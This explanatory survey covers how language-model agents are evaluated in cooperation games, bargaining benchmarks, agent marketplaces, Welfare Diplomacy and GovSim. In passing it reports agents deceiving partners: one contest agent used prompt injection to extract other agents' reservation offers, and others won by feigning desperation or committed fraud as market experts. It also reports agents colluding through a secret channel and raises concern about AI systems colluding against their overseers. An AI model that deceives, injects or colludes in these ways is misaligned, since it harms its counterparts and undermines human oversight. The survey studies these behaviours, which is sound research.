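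Taking turns is a skill in its own right, and GPT-4 lacked it in 2023. Akata and colleagues tested it with the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones. People who play it repeatedly often alternate between the two options. GPT-4 failed to alternate with a script that did this, even though it could predict the script's moves. It did better when the prompt asked it to predict the script's move before choosing. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), a framework for comparing models in such games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds and GPT-4o coordinated moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The 25 models Affonso tested matched their partners' choices between 62% and 85% of the time in six coordination games, a much narrower range than their cooperation rates.

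The sharpest difference between recent models appears in the last round. Affonso's prompt announces ten rounds, and people in comparable experiments still cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the tenth. The models' cooperation rates were:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
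| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso interprets Opus's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, partly because it mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its rationales even in round ten, but allows that Opus may just not be inclined to apply backward induction here. The figures fit either interpretation, since Opus cooperates about as often in round ten as in round nine, like a player that keeps reciprocating and ignores the end of the game. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 clearly take the end into account, and a partner who trusted them through nine rounds would lose out in the tenth.

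The average cooperation rate over a whole match barely reflects defection in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 62.5% of its moves in rounds one to nine and never in round ten, which lowered its overall rate by only about six percentage points, to 56.2%.

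## Bargaining tests: deals reached, joint gains and the share an agent keeps

In a bargaining test, two or more agents exchange offers in ordinary language and gain something only if they agree on terms. Talks can end without a deal, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma every pair of moves has a payoff. Researchers have scored bargaining agents by how often they reach a deal, how much the deals are worth to all the agents combined, and how much of that value each agent keeps.

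### Surplus and walk-away values

Suppose the owner of a bicycle will sell it for no less than $50, and a buyer will pay no more than $56. These limits are their walk-away values. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the $6 between the limits is the surplus they can share. At $53 each gains $3, while at $55 the seller gains $5 and the buyer $1. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

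In a bargain over price alone, the price determines how the surplus is divided but does not change its size. Negotiation researchers call such a bargain distributive. A bargain over several issues can be integrative, which means that the right trades increase the total. Suppose a landlord and a tenant must settle the rent and the length of the lease. A favourable rent is worth 4 points to the landlord and 2 to the tenant, and a favourable lease length is worth 2 to the landlord and 4 to the tenant. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 3 points, for a total of 6. If the landlord gets a favourable rent and the tenant gets a favourable lease length, each gets 4, for a total of 8. Finding such trades is called creating value, and taking a larger share of the total is called claiming value.

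### Five ways to score a bargain

The deal rate is the share of encounters that end in a deal. Own gain per completed deal is the agent's average gain in those encounters alone, while own gain per encounter also counts the failures, as zeros. If $d$ is the deal rate and $g$ the own gain per completed deal,

$$\text{own gain per encounter} = d \times g .$$

Joint gain adds up what all parties gain, again with zeros for failures. Fairness measures how evenly they split a deal. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, a benchmark of three kinds of economic game, compute it from the share $p$ that one of the two players gets:

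$$\text{fairness} = 1 - 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

An even split scores 1, and a split in which one player takes everything scores 0.

In a hypothetical test, two agents each bargain with a partner over a surplus of 6. Agent A always reaches a deal at 3 each. Agent B demands 5, which leaves 1 for its partner, and reaches a deal 70% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 100% | 70% |
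| Own gain per completed deal | 3 | 5 |
| Own gain per encounter | 3 | 3.5 |
| Partner's gain per encounter | 3 | 0.7 |
| Joint gain per encounter | 6 | 4.2 |
| Fairness of completed deals | 1 | 0.56 |

B has the higher own gain, both per deal and per encounter, but A scores higher on every other measure, including Nash welfare (the product of the gains), which is 9 for A and 5 for B in completed deals. Per encounter, B gains half a point more than A, while B's partners gain 2.3 points less than A's.

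B earns more than A per encounter only if its closing rate $d$ is above 60% ($5d > 3$). Its gain per completed deal is 5 at any closing rate. If only one partner in ten accepted, B would earn 0.5 per encounter, a sixth of what A earns, but would still rank first on gain per deal.

### Agreeing often and agreeing well

Models from 2023 often failed to reach a deal. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models negotiate matters such as a rental agreement. Each model saw only its own payoff table. At every turn it wrote a private note and then a public message, and talks lasted at most ten rounds. Both sides scored zero if they failed to agree on any issue. Every model played both roles and both starting positions, to cancel out the advantages of either. To qualify, a model had to reach at least one agreement with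 a copy of itself in ten attempts, which Meta's Llama 2 models failed to do.

When a model bargains against itself over a single distributive issue, it must average exactly half of the payoff in its completed deals, so only the deal rate is useful for comparing models. Claude 2 reached a deal in 88% of these games, GPT-4 in 75%, GPT-3.5 in 53%, Google's chat-bison in 35% and Cohere's Command in 10%.

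The results are more interesting for what Davidson and colleagues call compatible issues, on which both sides want the same thing but do not know it. Their example is two people who share a pizza and both like a lot of cheese. The best possible payoff here is 1 for each side:

| Model (self-play, one compatible issue) | Deal rate | Own gain per deal | Own gain per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 75% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
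| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Command | 60% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| chat-bison | 46% | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Claude 2 reached deals most often, but on the worst terms. Its copies compromised on an issue where their interests did not conflict. GPT-4's deals were almost ideal, but it failed to reach one in 42% of games. It had the highest gain per game, though its lead of 0.03 over GPT-3.5 is much smaller than the standard errors of around 0.1.

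None of these five models created much value through trades. When two distributive issues mattered differently to the two sides, the models earned between 0.52 and 0.56 per completed deal, hardly more than the 0.5 they would get without any trade. GPT-4 reached a deal in only 5% of these games.

When different models played each other, GPT-3.5 was the strongest negotiator overall. In games with a single distributive issue, it reached a deal slightly less often than GPT-4 (57% of games against 59%) but took a larger share of the payoff per deal (0.61 against 0.46). It therefore averaged 0.34 per encounter, compared with 0.27 for GPT-4. GPT-4 kept its lead only in gain per deal in games with room for cooperation. The figures come from about 25 runs per model, except for GPT-4, which had about 15.

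Deal rates also drew closer together in cross-play. Across all games, chat-bison's rose from 19% to 43% and Claude 2's fell from 61% to 50%. Some of this convergence comes from the metric itself, because every failed negotiation counts against both parties. A model that rarely reaches deals therefore lowers its partners' rates, while its own rate rises when it plays with models that reach them more often.

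### Deals among six parties

With more than two parties, a deal can succeed and still leave someone worse off. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a teaching exercise in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. The parties include the company that proposes the project, a funder with a veto, and environmentalists who want constraints. They negotiate five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, up to 100 points for a whole deal, and a secret minimum score. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. About 55 of the 720 deals pass, so a random proposal would pass about 8% of the time.

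After the agents had taken 24 turns, the proposer put forward a final deal. With the best prompt, GPT-4's final deal passed in 81% of games but satisfied all six parties in only 33%. In almost half of the games, the deal passed but left one party below its walk-away value. Every game included a passing proposal at some stage, so in the 19% that failed, the proposer had put forward a workable deal and then dropped it.

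In Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests, the prompt affected the results as much as the model did. Their instructions led the agents through several steps of private reasoning before each offer. With all the steps included, GPT-4 agents reached a passing deal in 15% of games and GPT-3.5 agents in 20%, a difference of one game in 20. GPT-4 reached 81% only when the prompt no longer asked it to calculate its own score for earlier offers or to list candidate deals. Also removing the request to infer what the other agents wanted lowered the rate to 60%. Although the two models had similar deal rates with the full prompt, 19% of the deals that GPT-3.5 agents proposed fell below their own minimum, and none of the GPT-4 agents' proposals did.

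Abdelnabi and colleagues also score every proposal by its value to the agent that makes it and by its average value to all six parties. In GPT-4's successful games, the proposer's own score fell over successive proposals while the collective score rose. Both scores measure what an agent proposes, which may differ from what it gets in the final deal.

Some games included a greedy agent, told to get as much as possible for itself while still aiming for a deal. The compromising agents sometimes responded by giving more weight to its demands. In other games, a saboteur tried to isolate one party by pushing deals that only that party would oppose. Testing only compromising agents would not show how a group copes with either.

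### Fairness, patience and failed talks

Shapira and colleagues report efficiency and fairness for each game alongside the agent's own gain. In their bargaining game, Alice and Bob take turns to propose a division of a sum of money. Delay makes the money worth less to each of them, by a discount factor $\delta$ for every round that passes. If they agree in round $t$ and Alice gets the share $p$, then

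$$\text{efficiency} = \delta_A^{\,t-1}\, p + \delta_B^{\,t-1} (1-p).$$

If both have a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement in the first round scores 1 and an agreement in the third scores 0.81.

Failed talks score 0 on efficiency but 1 on fairness, because both players end up with the same amount. Agent B's average fairness therefore rises as its demands cause more talks to fail. Its completed deals score 0.56 on fairness, so its average is 0.69 if it closes 70% of the time and 0.96, almost as good as A's, if it closes 10% of the time. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a failed deal is both the fairest and the least efficient outcome, so a fairness score means little without the efficiency score.

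An even split is also not what theory predicts for rational bargainers. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when the players can go on making offers for ever and know each other's discount factors, they should agree at once, with Alice, who proposes first, getting

$$p^* = \frac{1-\delta_B}{1-\delta_A \delta_B}.$$

If Alice is patient ($\delta_A = 0.95$) and Bob is not ($\delta_B = 0.8$), her share is 0.2/0.24, or five sixths, which is what agent B demands. Shapira and colleagues use both discount factors, among others, so an agent that bargained perfectly in that setting would score 0.56 for fairness.

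Thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025 played about 80,000 games in 1,320 configurations. No model was consistently best on any measure, and each model's results depended strongly on which model it faced. The 3,405 people who played against the models either beat all of them or trailed all of them, depending on the game and the role.

The rules also made a large difference in a second game, in which a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The outcome is efficient if they trade exactly when the buyer values the product more than the seller does. Telling the players each other's valuations raised efficiency by roughly 7 to 13 percentage points, while letting them add free text to their offers changed it by at most 2 points. Players apparently missed deals mainly because they did not know what the other side could accept.

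### Warmth, pressure and deceit

The largest study of negotiating style is a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran every agent on GPT-4o mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Every pair of agents negotiated the sale of a chair, which is distributive, and a tenancy and a job offer, which are integrative, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the study had appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by June 2026, with more than 180,000 negotiations.

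Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals in all the scenarios. In the integrative scenarios, they also earned more points for themselves per encounter and created more joint value. But among completed deals alone, warm agents earned less than cold ones and no longer created significantly more joint value. Dominant agents earned more per completed deal but created less joint value.

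So warmth raised an agent's own gain per encounter but lowered its own gain per deal, as in a contest between A and a version of B that closes less than 60% of the time. Warm agents may have gained less per deal without bargaining more softly, because an agent that closes with the toughest partners adds some poor deals to its average, while an agent that reaches an impasse with them leaves those encounters out. The researchers also didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones.

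The widest gap between metrics involved subjective value, a rating of how the other side felt about the negotiation. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal the offers they might accept, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for subjective value. The overall winner planned its negotiations in detail and guarded its plans against such attacks. It closed 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, the 97th for subjective value and the 93rd for value claimed. Language models gave the subjective value ratings, but these correlated moderately (0.54) with ratings from people who negotiated against the agents.

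Deceit also helped models win in an earlier benchmark. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude on a platform called NegotiationArena. GPT-4 negotiated best overall, and a model could win substantially more often by pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively. But an agent can win without earning much, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agent B gets the larger share of every deal it makes and agent A never does, so B would beat A on wins even if B closed only one deal in ten.

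In the third game in *GLEE*, honesty lowers the seller's gain and raises the buyer's. The seller knows whether a product is good, chooses whether to recommend it, and earns 1 from any sale. If half of the products are good, the price is 1, and a good product is worth 1.25 to the buyer and a bad one nothing, an honest seller makes a sale in 50% of rounds and the buyer gains an average of 0.125 per round. A seller who also recommends a quarter of the bad products sells in 62.5% of rounds, provided that the buyer still follows the recommendations. The buyer's average gain then drops to zero, the lowest level at which following the recommendations is no worse than ignoring them.

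When sellers could write free text instead of a bare recommendation, buyers bought fewer of the good products and more of the bad ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that when a seller's claim can be factually right or wrong, the seller can earn trust by behaving consistently, and free text only adds noise.

Markets of agents show a similar conflict. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies markets where experts, such as car mechanics, know better than their customers what the customers need. It reports that fraud was common, and often nearly universal, among experts with selfish instructions or none. Competition pushed these experts' prices down to between 2.7 and 4.7, compared with more than 5 in a similar experiment with people. Experts with an aversion to inequality charged about as much as the human experts. But markets whose experts cared about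 others' payoffs were by far the most efficient, so a benchmark based only on low prices would have ranked the fraudulent markets too high.

### Recent models close almost every deal

By 2026 the deal rate had stopped telling leading models apart. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, had 13 models haggle over a price with a simulated partner. A program with a hidden walk-away value, urgency and attitude makes the partner's decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. Each model played the same 1,800 episodes. In a third of them no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal. The models recognised this almost without exception, and the figures below cover the other 1,200 episodes:

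| Agent | Deal rate | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Script that concedes 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

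Claude Opus 4.6 leads per encounter and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, leads per deal, though the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Doubao, from ByteDance, has the highest deal rate of any model but ranks twelfth of 13 on own gain. A simple script that gives up 30% of its remaining bargaining room with every offer closes as many deals as Doubao.

Zhang and colleagues rank the models by how much they win for their users, but the same figures support the opposite order. When the two sides negotiate only over price, every deal divides the whole surplus, so the joint gain as a share of the available surplus is roughly the deal rate. Doubao ranks first among the models on that measure, and its average split of 52 to 48 is also the closest to even. The model that wins the most for its users leaves the other side about 30% of the surplus in each deal.

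In the table, GPT-4o mini closes only about half of the possible deals. It was also the model behind every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' contest, where warm instructions helped mainly by preventing impasses. A model that already closes 99% of possible deals has few impasses left to prevent, so warmth may help newer models less, at least against partners as accommodating as this simulated one.

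Newer models still respond to the other side's tone. All 13 won a smaller share of the surplus, by between 0.009 and 0.063, when the partner's messages revealed its attitude than when they revealed little. This is surprising, since the revealing messages contained useful information. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to friendly messages that led the models to make needless concessions and to pressure that disrupted their play.

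Joint gain also looks nearly perfect until the measure accounts for delay. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents closed 98.9% of deals and realised 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would need 1.25. After discounting for delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the surplus, against 96.4% for the rational benchmark, and most of their loss came from the delay.

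Other recent benchmarks also measure how people would judge the result. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on utility, negotiating power and the value of what they acquire in nine settings, including ones with deception or a monopoly. Models with ordinary prompts often bargained differently from how people preferred, and feedback based on these scores improved their negotiating.

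### Agents that trade for people

In most of these tests, researchers invent the payoffs, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, Claude briefly interviewed each of 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents, each with a $100 budget, then traded for them without consulting them again. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

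In two parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Across all the markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

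The price differences are claimed value, since every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. The additional deals could have created value, but Opus may have closed some that another agent would otherwise have made. Computing the joint gain would require knowing what the items were worth to each person.

People with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly balanced, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, close to an even split. Perceived fairness is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the price. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had already found that, in simulated consumer markets, users with less capable agents lose significant sums to those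 with stronger ones.

Agents' instructions mattered much less than the choice of model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that difference came from the higher asking prices their owners had set. Aggressive buyers paid no less. This fits the idea that bargaining style has less influence on newer models, though a market among office colleagues is not a demanding test of it.

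Scoring a market by one side's gains raises the same problem as scoring one agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents act for customers and businesses, reports the total welfare of consumers. Agents came close to the best possible total when they could communicate well and started with the three most suitable businesses for each customer. That total leaves out what the businesses earned, so lower prices raise it even if the matches are no better.

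An agent can also bargain well for something its owner doesn't want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices talked with their agents for five minutes about their reading tastes, then sent them to trade books. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Reruns with other models and instructions again showed that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But the market fell short of the best allocation mostly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted, and less because of how they traded.

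## Welfare Diplomacy: joint welfare and resistance to exploitation

Welfare Diplomacy is a version of the board game Diplomacy in which all seven players can do well at once. Mukobi and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to test whether language-model agents can reach outcomes that are good for the whole group, and whether those outcomes survive an attack. In Diplomacy, a partner can also break an agreement and seize what the other side already owns, whereas in most bargaining tests the worst a partner can do is refuse a deal or take most of the surplus.

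### Why standard Diplomacy cannot measure cooperation

In the original Diplomacy, Allan Calhamer's game from 1959, each player runs one European power of the early twentieth century. The map has 34 supply centres, and a power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it owns. Each game year has three turns. In spring and autumn, the players exchange private messages and then submit their orders at the same time. In winter, they adjust their forces to match the number of centres they hold. The first player with 18 centres wins.

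Players in standard Diplomacy cooperate because a unit often needs an ally's support to dislodge a defender. But the game is zero-sum, so an alliance gains only at the expense of the players outside it, and no agreement can leave all seven better off. Collective return is therefore the same in a peaceful game as in a ruthless one.

Winning is also poor evidence of cooperation. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) describes a contest in which the most successful language models lied to and betrayed the others. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models played the standard game best, which may reflect only better strategy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen games between people and Cicero, an earlier Diplomacy agent from Meta. Cicero consistently outplayed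 the people, but it won through strategy, and its communication with them remained limited.

### Points for disarming

Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules of Diplomacy. After each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its military units. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no winner.

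A power with five centres and three units earns 2 points that year, and would earn 5 if it disbanded all its units. Most powers start with three centres and three units, so a power that holds its starting position earns nothing. Players therefore gain by disarming, but once a power has disarmed, others can easily take its centres and earn points from them.

The new rules aim to meet three criteria for a test of cooperative capabilities:

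- All players can do better by working together, and each has reason to do so.
- Skilled play depends more on skills that help everyone than on betrayal or on alliances against the rest.
- The players disagree about which of the good outcomes to choose, and risk a worse one if they cannot settle.

Standard Diplomacy fails all three. Simply ending the game early and rewarding players for the centres they hold could have made it less hostile, provided each extra centre counted for less than the one before. But Mukobi and colleagues suspect that players would then occupy the neutral centres and stay there, which takes little cooperation. Disarming is harder, because players have to reduce their forces without tempting anyone to attack.

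### When disarmament is stable

A proof for a simplified board shows that mutual disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium. Each of at least six players starts with one unit in a home centre and has a neutral centre next door. In the first year, everyone moves into their neutral centre. With two centres and one unit, each player now earns 1 point a year. In the winter of an agreed year $k$, all players disband their units, and from then on they earn 2 points a year. Over $T$ years, each player collects

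$$(k-1) + 2(T-k+1) = 2T-k+1$$

points. In a ten-year game, that makes 20 points if they disarm in the first winter and 11 if they wait until the last.

The agreement holds if the other players respond to any breach by seizing the offender's centres. Suppose one player keeps its unit and builds a second in year $k$. It immediately gives up 2 points. The next year it can take up to two centres from its disarmed neighbours, which at best makes up the loss, and after two years it can be 1 point ahead. By then the others have begun to rearm, and in the third year they can take back enough to wipe out the gain. The threat fails to deter a breach only if exactly two years remain after the disarmament. In a ten-year game, the players can therefore agree to disarm in any winter except the eighth.

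If all the players wait until the last winter to disarm, nobody has time to attack an undefended neighbour. Disarming in the first winter earns more points, but the players must then be able to rearm and act together against anyone who cheats. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that players may not want to carry out a threat to punish a cheat, because doing so may lose them points. They also only conjecture that the full game has similar equilibria.

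A second version of the board creates a bargaining problem by giving two players only one neutral centre to compete for. Whoever gets the centre earns 20 points over ten years, and the other earns 10. Both outcomes are stable and waste no points, but each player prefers the one where it gets the centre. If both keep trying to move in, they block each other and neither gets it.

### Nash welfare in self-play

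The first metric applies to games in which copies of the same agent play all seven powers. If $u_i$ is the number of points that power $i$ earns per year,

$$\text{root Nash welfare} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{7} u_i\right)^{1/7}.$$

The seventh root turns the product back into points per year. To find an upper limit, Mukobi and colleagues wrote a fixed policy that divides the map peacefully in the first year, with five centres for each power except Italy, which gets four. All powers then disband their units at once. The result is $(5^6 \times 4)^{1/7}$, or about 4.84.

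### The constructed exploiter

To estimate exploitability, the second metric, Mukobi and colleagues built an exploiter that plays in three phases:

1. It begins as an ordinary GPT-4 agent and takes part in the general disarmament.
2. When the other players have ten or fewer units left, or after three years, it switches to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for standard Diplomacy without messages. This policy conquers territory while the others are least able to defend it.
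3. When an exploiter holds more than ten centres, or two years remain, it switches back to GPT-4, disbands its units and collects points.

Language models that the researchers simply prompted to exploit the others were much less effective.

The score compares what an exploiter earns with what the same power earns in ordinary self-play. For coalitions of $k$ exploiters,

$$E_k = \max_{C \in \mathcal{C}_k}\ \min_{i \in C}\ \left(u_i^{C} - u_i^{\text{self-play}}\right),$$

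where $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the list of coalitions tested and $u_i^{C}$ is what power $i$ earns per year when the members of $C$ exploit the rest. The minimum picks out the member that gains least, so a coalition scores above zero only if all its members profit. The maximum then selects the most successful coalition. The researchers tried five powers as single exploiters and five pairs of powers that do not border each other.

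Adding a second exploiter lowered the score, even though two exploiters conquered more of the map than one. Suppose each power earns 3 points a year in self-play. If a single exploiter earns 8, the score is 5. If two exploiters earn 6 and 5, they take 11 points between them, but the score is only 2, because the less successful one earned 2 more than in self-play. The exploiters also could not plan their attacks together. The lower score for pairs is therefore not evidence that the agents resist two attackers better than one.

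The estimate could be too low, because a better exploiter might gain more. It could also be too high, because each coalition played only one game against each model, and taking the maximum over five single games favours whichever exploiter was luckiest. The score also depends on self-play. If a model's copies earn little together, an exploiter has a lower baseline to beat, so a difference in scores between two models need not mean that one defends itself better.

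### What the 2023 models did

Mukobi and colleagues tested GPT-4, its base version without further training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. Each game lasted ten in-game years, with three rounds of messages per turn. For each turn, the prompt contained the rules, the current messages, summaries of earlier ones, recent orders and the state of the board. The model answered with private reasoning, orders and messages. Most games used more than three million prompt tokens, so they could afford only five games per condition.

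GPT-4 achieved the highest Nash welfare, and Claude 2.0 also did better than random play. Many of the other agents did not, and Claude Instant came last. Most models wrote legal orders in the right format, so the low scores mainly reflect poor strategy. Llama 2, for example, captured no new centres and alternated between disbanding units and building them.

Copies of GPT-4 occupied neutral centres, soon started to disband their units, and never rearmed. They hardly bargained. When Austria and Turkey both wanted Bulgaria, Austria gave it up as soon as Turkey mentioned its own plans. The game can create hard bargaining problems, but players this accommodating barely face them. Human Diplomacy players who commented on the rules without having tried them thought an early, lasting agreement among all seven powers was extremely unlikely.

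This peaceful play depended on the rules. In standard Diplomacy, the agents captured one another's centres much more often, and GPT-4 described its attacks as defensive.

The exploiter tests showed that no threat backed GPT-4's disarmament, and even a single exploiter could profit. In one game, Germany captured a home centre from England, which had no units left but still reasoned that Germany was upholding its non-aggression pacts. Austria noticed the aggression but disbanded its only unit anyway to earn another point. In another game, Russia took every centre Turkey owned, and Turkey concluded that its strategy of disbanding had been a success. The agents failed to defend obvious targets and did not organise joint resistance even when they recognised a threat.

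### Why high welfare was not enough

Judged on welfare alone, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 would have looked like successful cooperators. Players rarely attacked in GPT-4's self-play games, so an agent that would defend itself could score the same as one that wouldn't. In the extreme case, the fixed policy used to set the upper limit has the highest possible Nash welfare, but it disbands all its units in the first year and never rebuilds, so any neighbour with an army could overrun it. The stable agreement on the simplified board looks just as peaceful while everyone keeps to it. The two can be told apart only when someone deviates, just as tit-for-tat looks like always-cooperate until somebody defects.

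Low exploitability alone would not be enough either, because powers that kept a unit for every centre would be hard to exploit but would earn no points.

Mukobi and colleagues conclude that their agents lack the ability to punish defectors. This conclusion is well supported for GPT-4, whose reasoning they examined in detail. Their broader claim that most of the agents reach high welfare is harder to accept, since only two clearly beat random play. They acknowledge that they ran few games and tested each agent only with its own copies and with exploiters, never in groups of different models. They also note that both metrics use only the players' payoffs, and that a systematic analysis of the messages and reasoning could reveal much more. They warn that agents tuned to the benchmark might seem more cooperative in tests than in actual use, and that results from Diplomacy may not carry over to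 the real world.

### Later runs

Nobody appears to have published results of the exploiter test for a model from 2025 or 2026, so the finding that agents disarm without being able to deter an attack has been shown only for the 2023 models. Two later studies reuse parts of Welfare Diplomacy. One, *DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses its Diplomacy prompts to test GPT-4o and five other models from 2023 and 2024, then combines the results with those from other games to score broad abilities. GPT-4o got the highest score for team collaboration, but that score also includes its play in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and does not show how well it would withstand an exploiter.

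In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B played all seven powers in four-year games, with five games per condition. Nash welfare was higher when the players could exchange meaningful messages than when they sent random ones or none. This agrees with the 2023 results, in which removing messages reduced welfare. In one game, Gemma's Germany announced in the first winter that it was cutting its forces to two units and hoped others would follow, much as GPT-4's powers had done. But no exploiter took part, so it is unknown whether Gemma would have defended itself any better.

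The study mainly examined translation. Four powers wrote in English and three in German, French or Arabic, and a translation model converted messages between them. The choice of language and translator changed the number of failed orders and contested provinces more than it changed welfare. Across 75 games, mistranslating "disarmament" as its opposite correlated with more conflicts (0.34) but almost not at all with average welfare (−0.04). A welfare score can therefore fail to reflect misunderstandings that disrupt play but barely lower welfare.

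Unlike the exploiter test, which measures only the attacker's gain, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much the group loses when some of its members are selfish. It mixes cooperative and selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4 to 256 players. Each mixture plays 200 times, and the score is the group's total reward, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest. With good cooperative strategies, the group's welfare should fall only gradually as the selfish share grows.

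### Cooperation or collusion

Mukobi and colleagues also leave open how to measure the difference between cooperation and collusion. Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others, as when four powers agree to divide up the other three. It uses many of the same skills as other forms of cooperation, such as finding a joint plan and keeping to it.

Nash welfare would fall if some powers colluded against others, because it includes the victims' payoffs. But it would also fall if the powers fought one another or misunderstood each other's plans. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate kinds of failure, and a single welfare score cannot show which one occurred. If the victims are not players, collusion can even raise the score. For example, sellers who fix prices get a high joint score if it leaves out their customers'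 losses. Mukobi and colleagues worry about a similar case, where more cooperative AI systems collude against the people who oversee them.

One way to define collusion is by the harm it causes. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues propose a general definition of this kind for learning agents in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) explains that the definition doesn't require a secret agreement or an intention to collude, because the harm can occur without either. The same paper objects that the definition assumes exact knowledge of each agent's incentives and leaves out communication, which it considers essential to collusion.

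Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure the harm as a loss to the goal that the whole group is supposed to pursue. If $F$ scores that goal, $x^*$ is the outcome of normal operation and $x^S$ is the outcome when a subset $S$ of the agents coordinates its choices, the loss is

$$\Delta = F(x^*) - F(x^S).$$

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a secret channel, and most of the models showed some tendency to collude without being told to. Agents often planned collusion in their messages but then chose harmless actions, so the researchers examine both messages and actions.

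This measure is hard to apply to Welfare Diplomacy, where each power pursues its own points and the group has no official goal. A researcher could choose one, such as the Nash welfare of all seven powers. Even then, a large loss would not prove collusion, because two powers could also cause one by playing badly without coordinating.

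## GovSim: how long a shared resource survives

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which tests whether language-model agents can share a common resource without exhausting it. Unlike a disarmed group in Welfare Diplomacy, a group in GovSim can't fall to an attacker, but its members can ruin everyone, themselves included, by taking too much. The headline scores are survival time, the number of months the resource lasts, and survival rate, the share of runs in which it lasts to the end.

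### How a run works

Five agents, all copies of one model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Every month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish unit by unit at random.
2. A mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it freely.
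3. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

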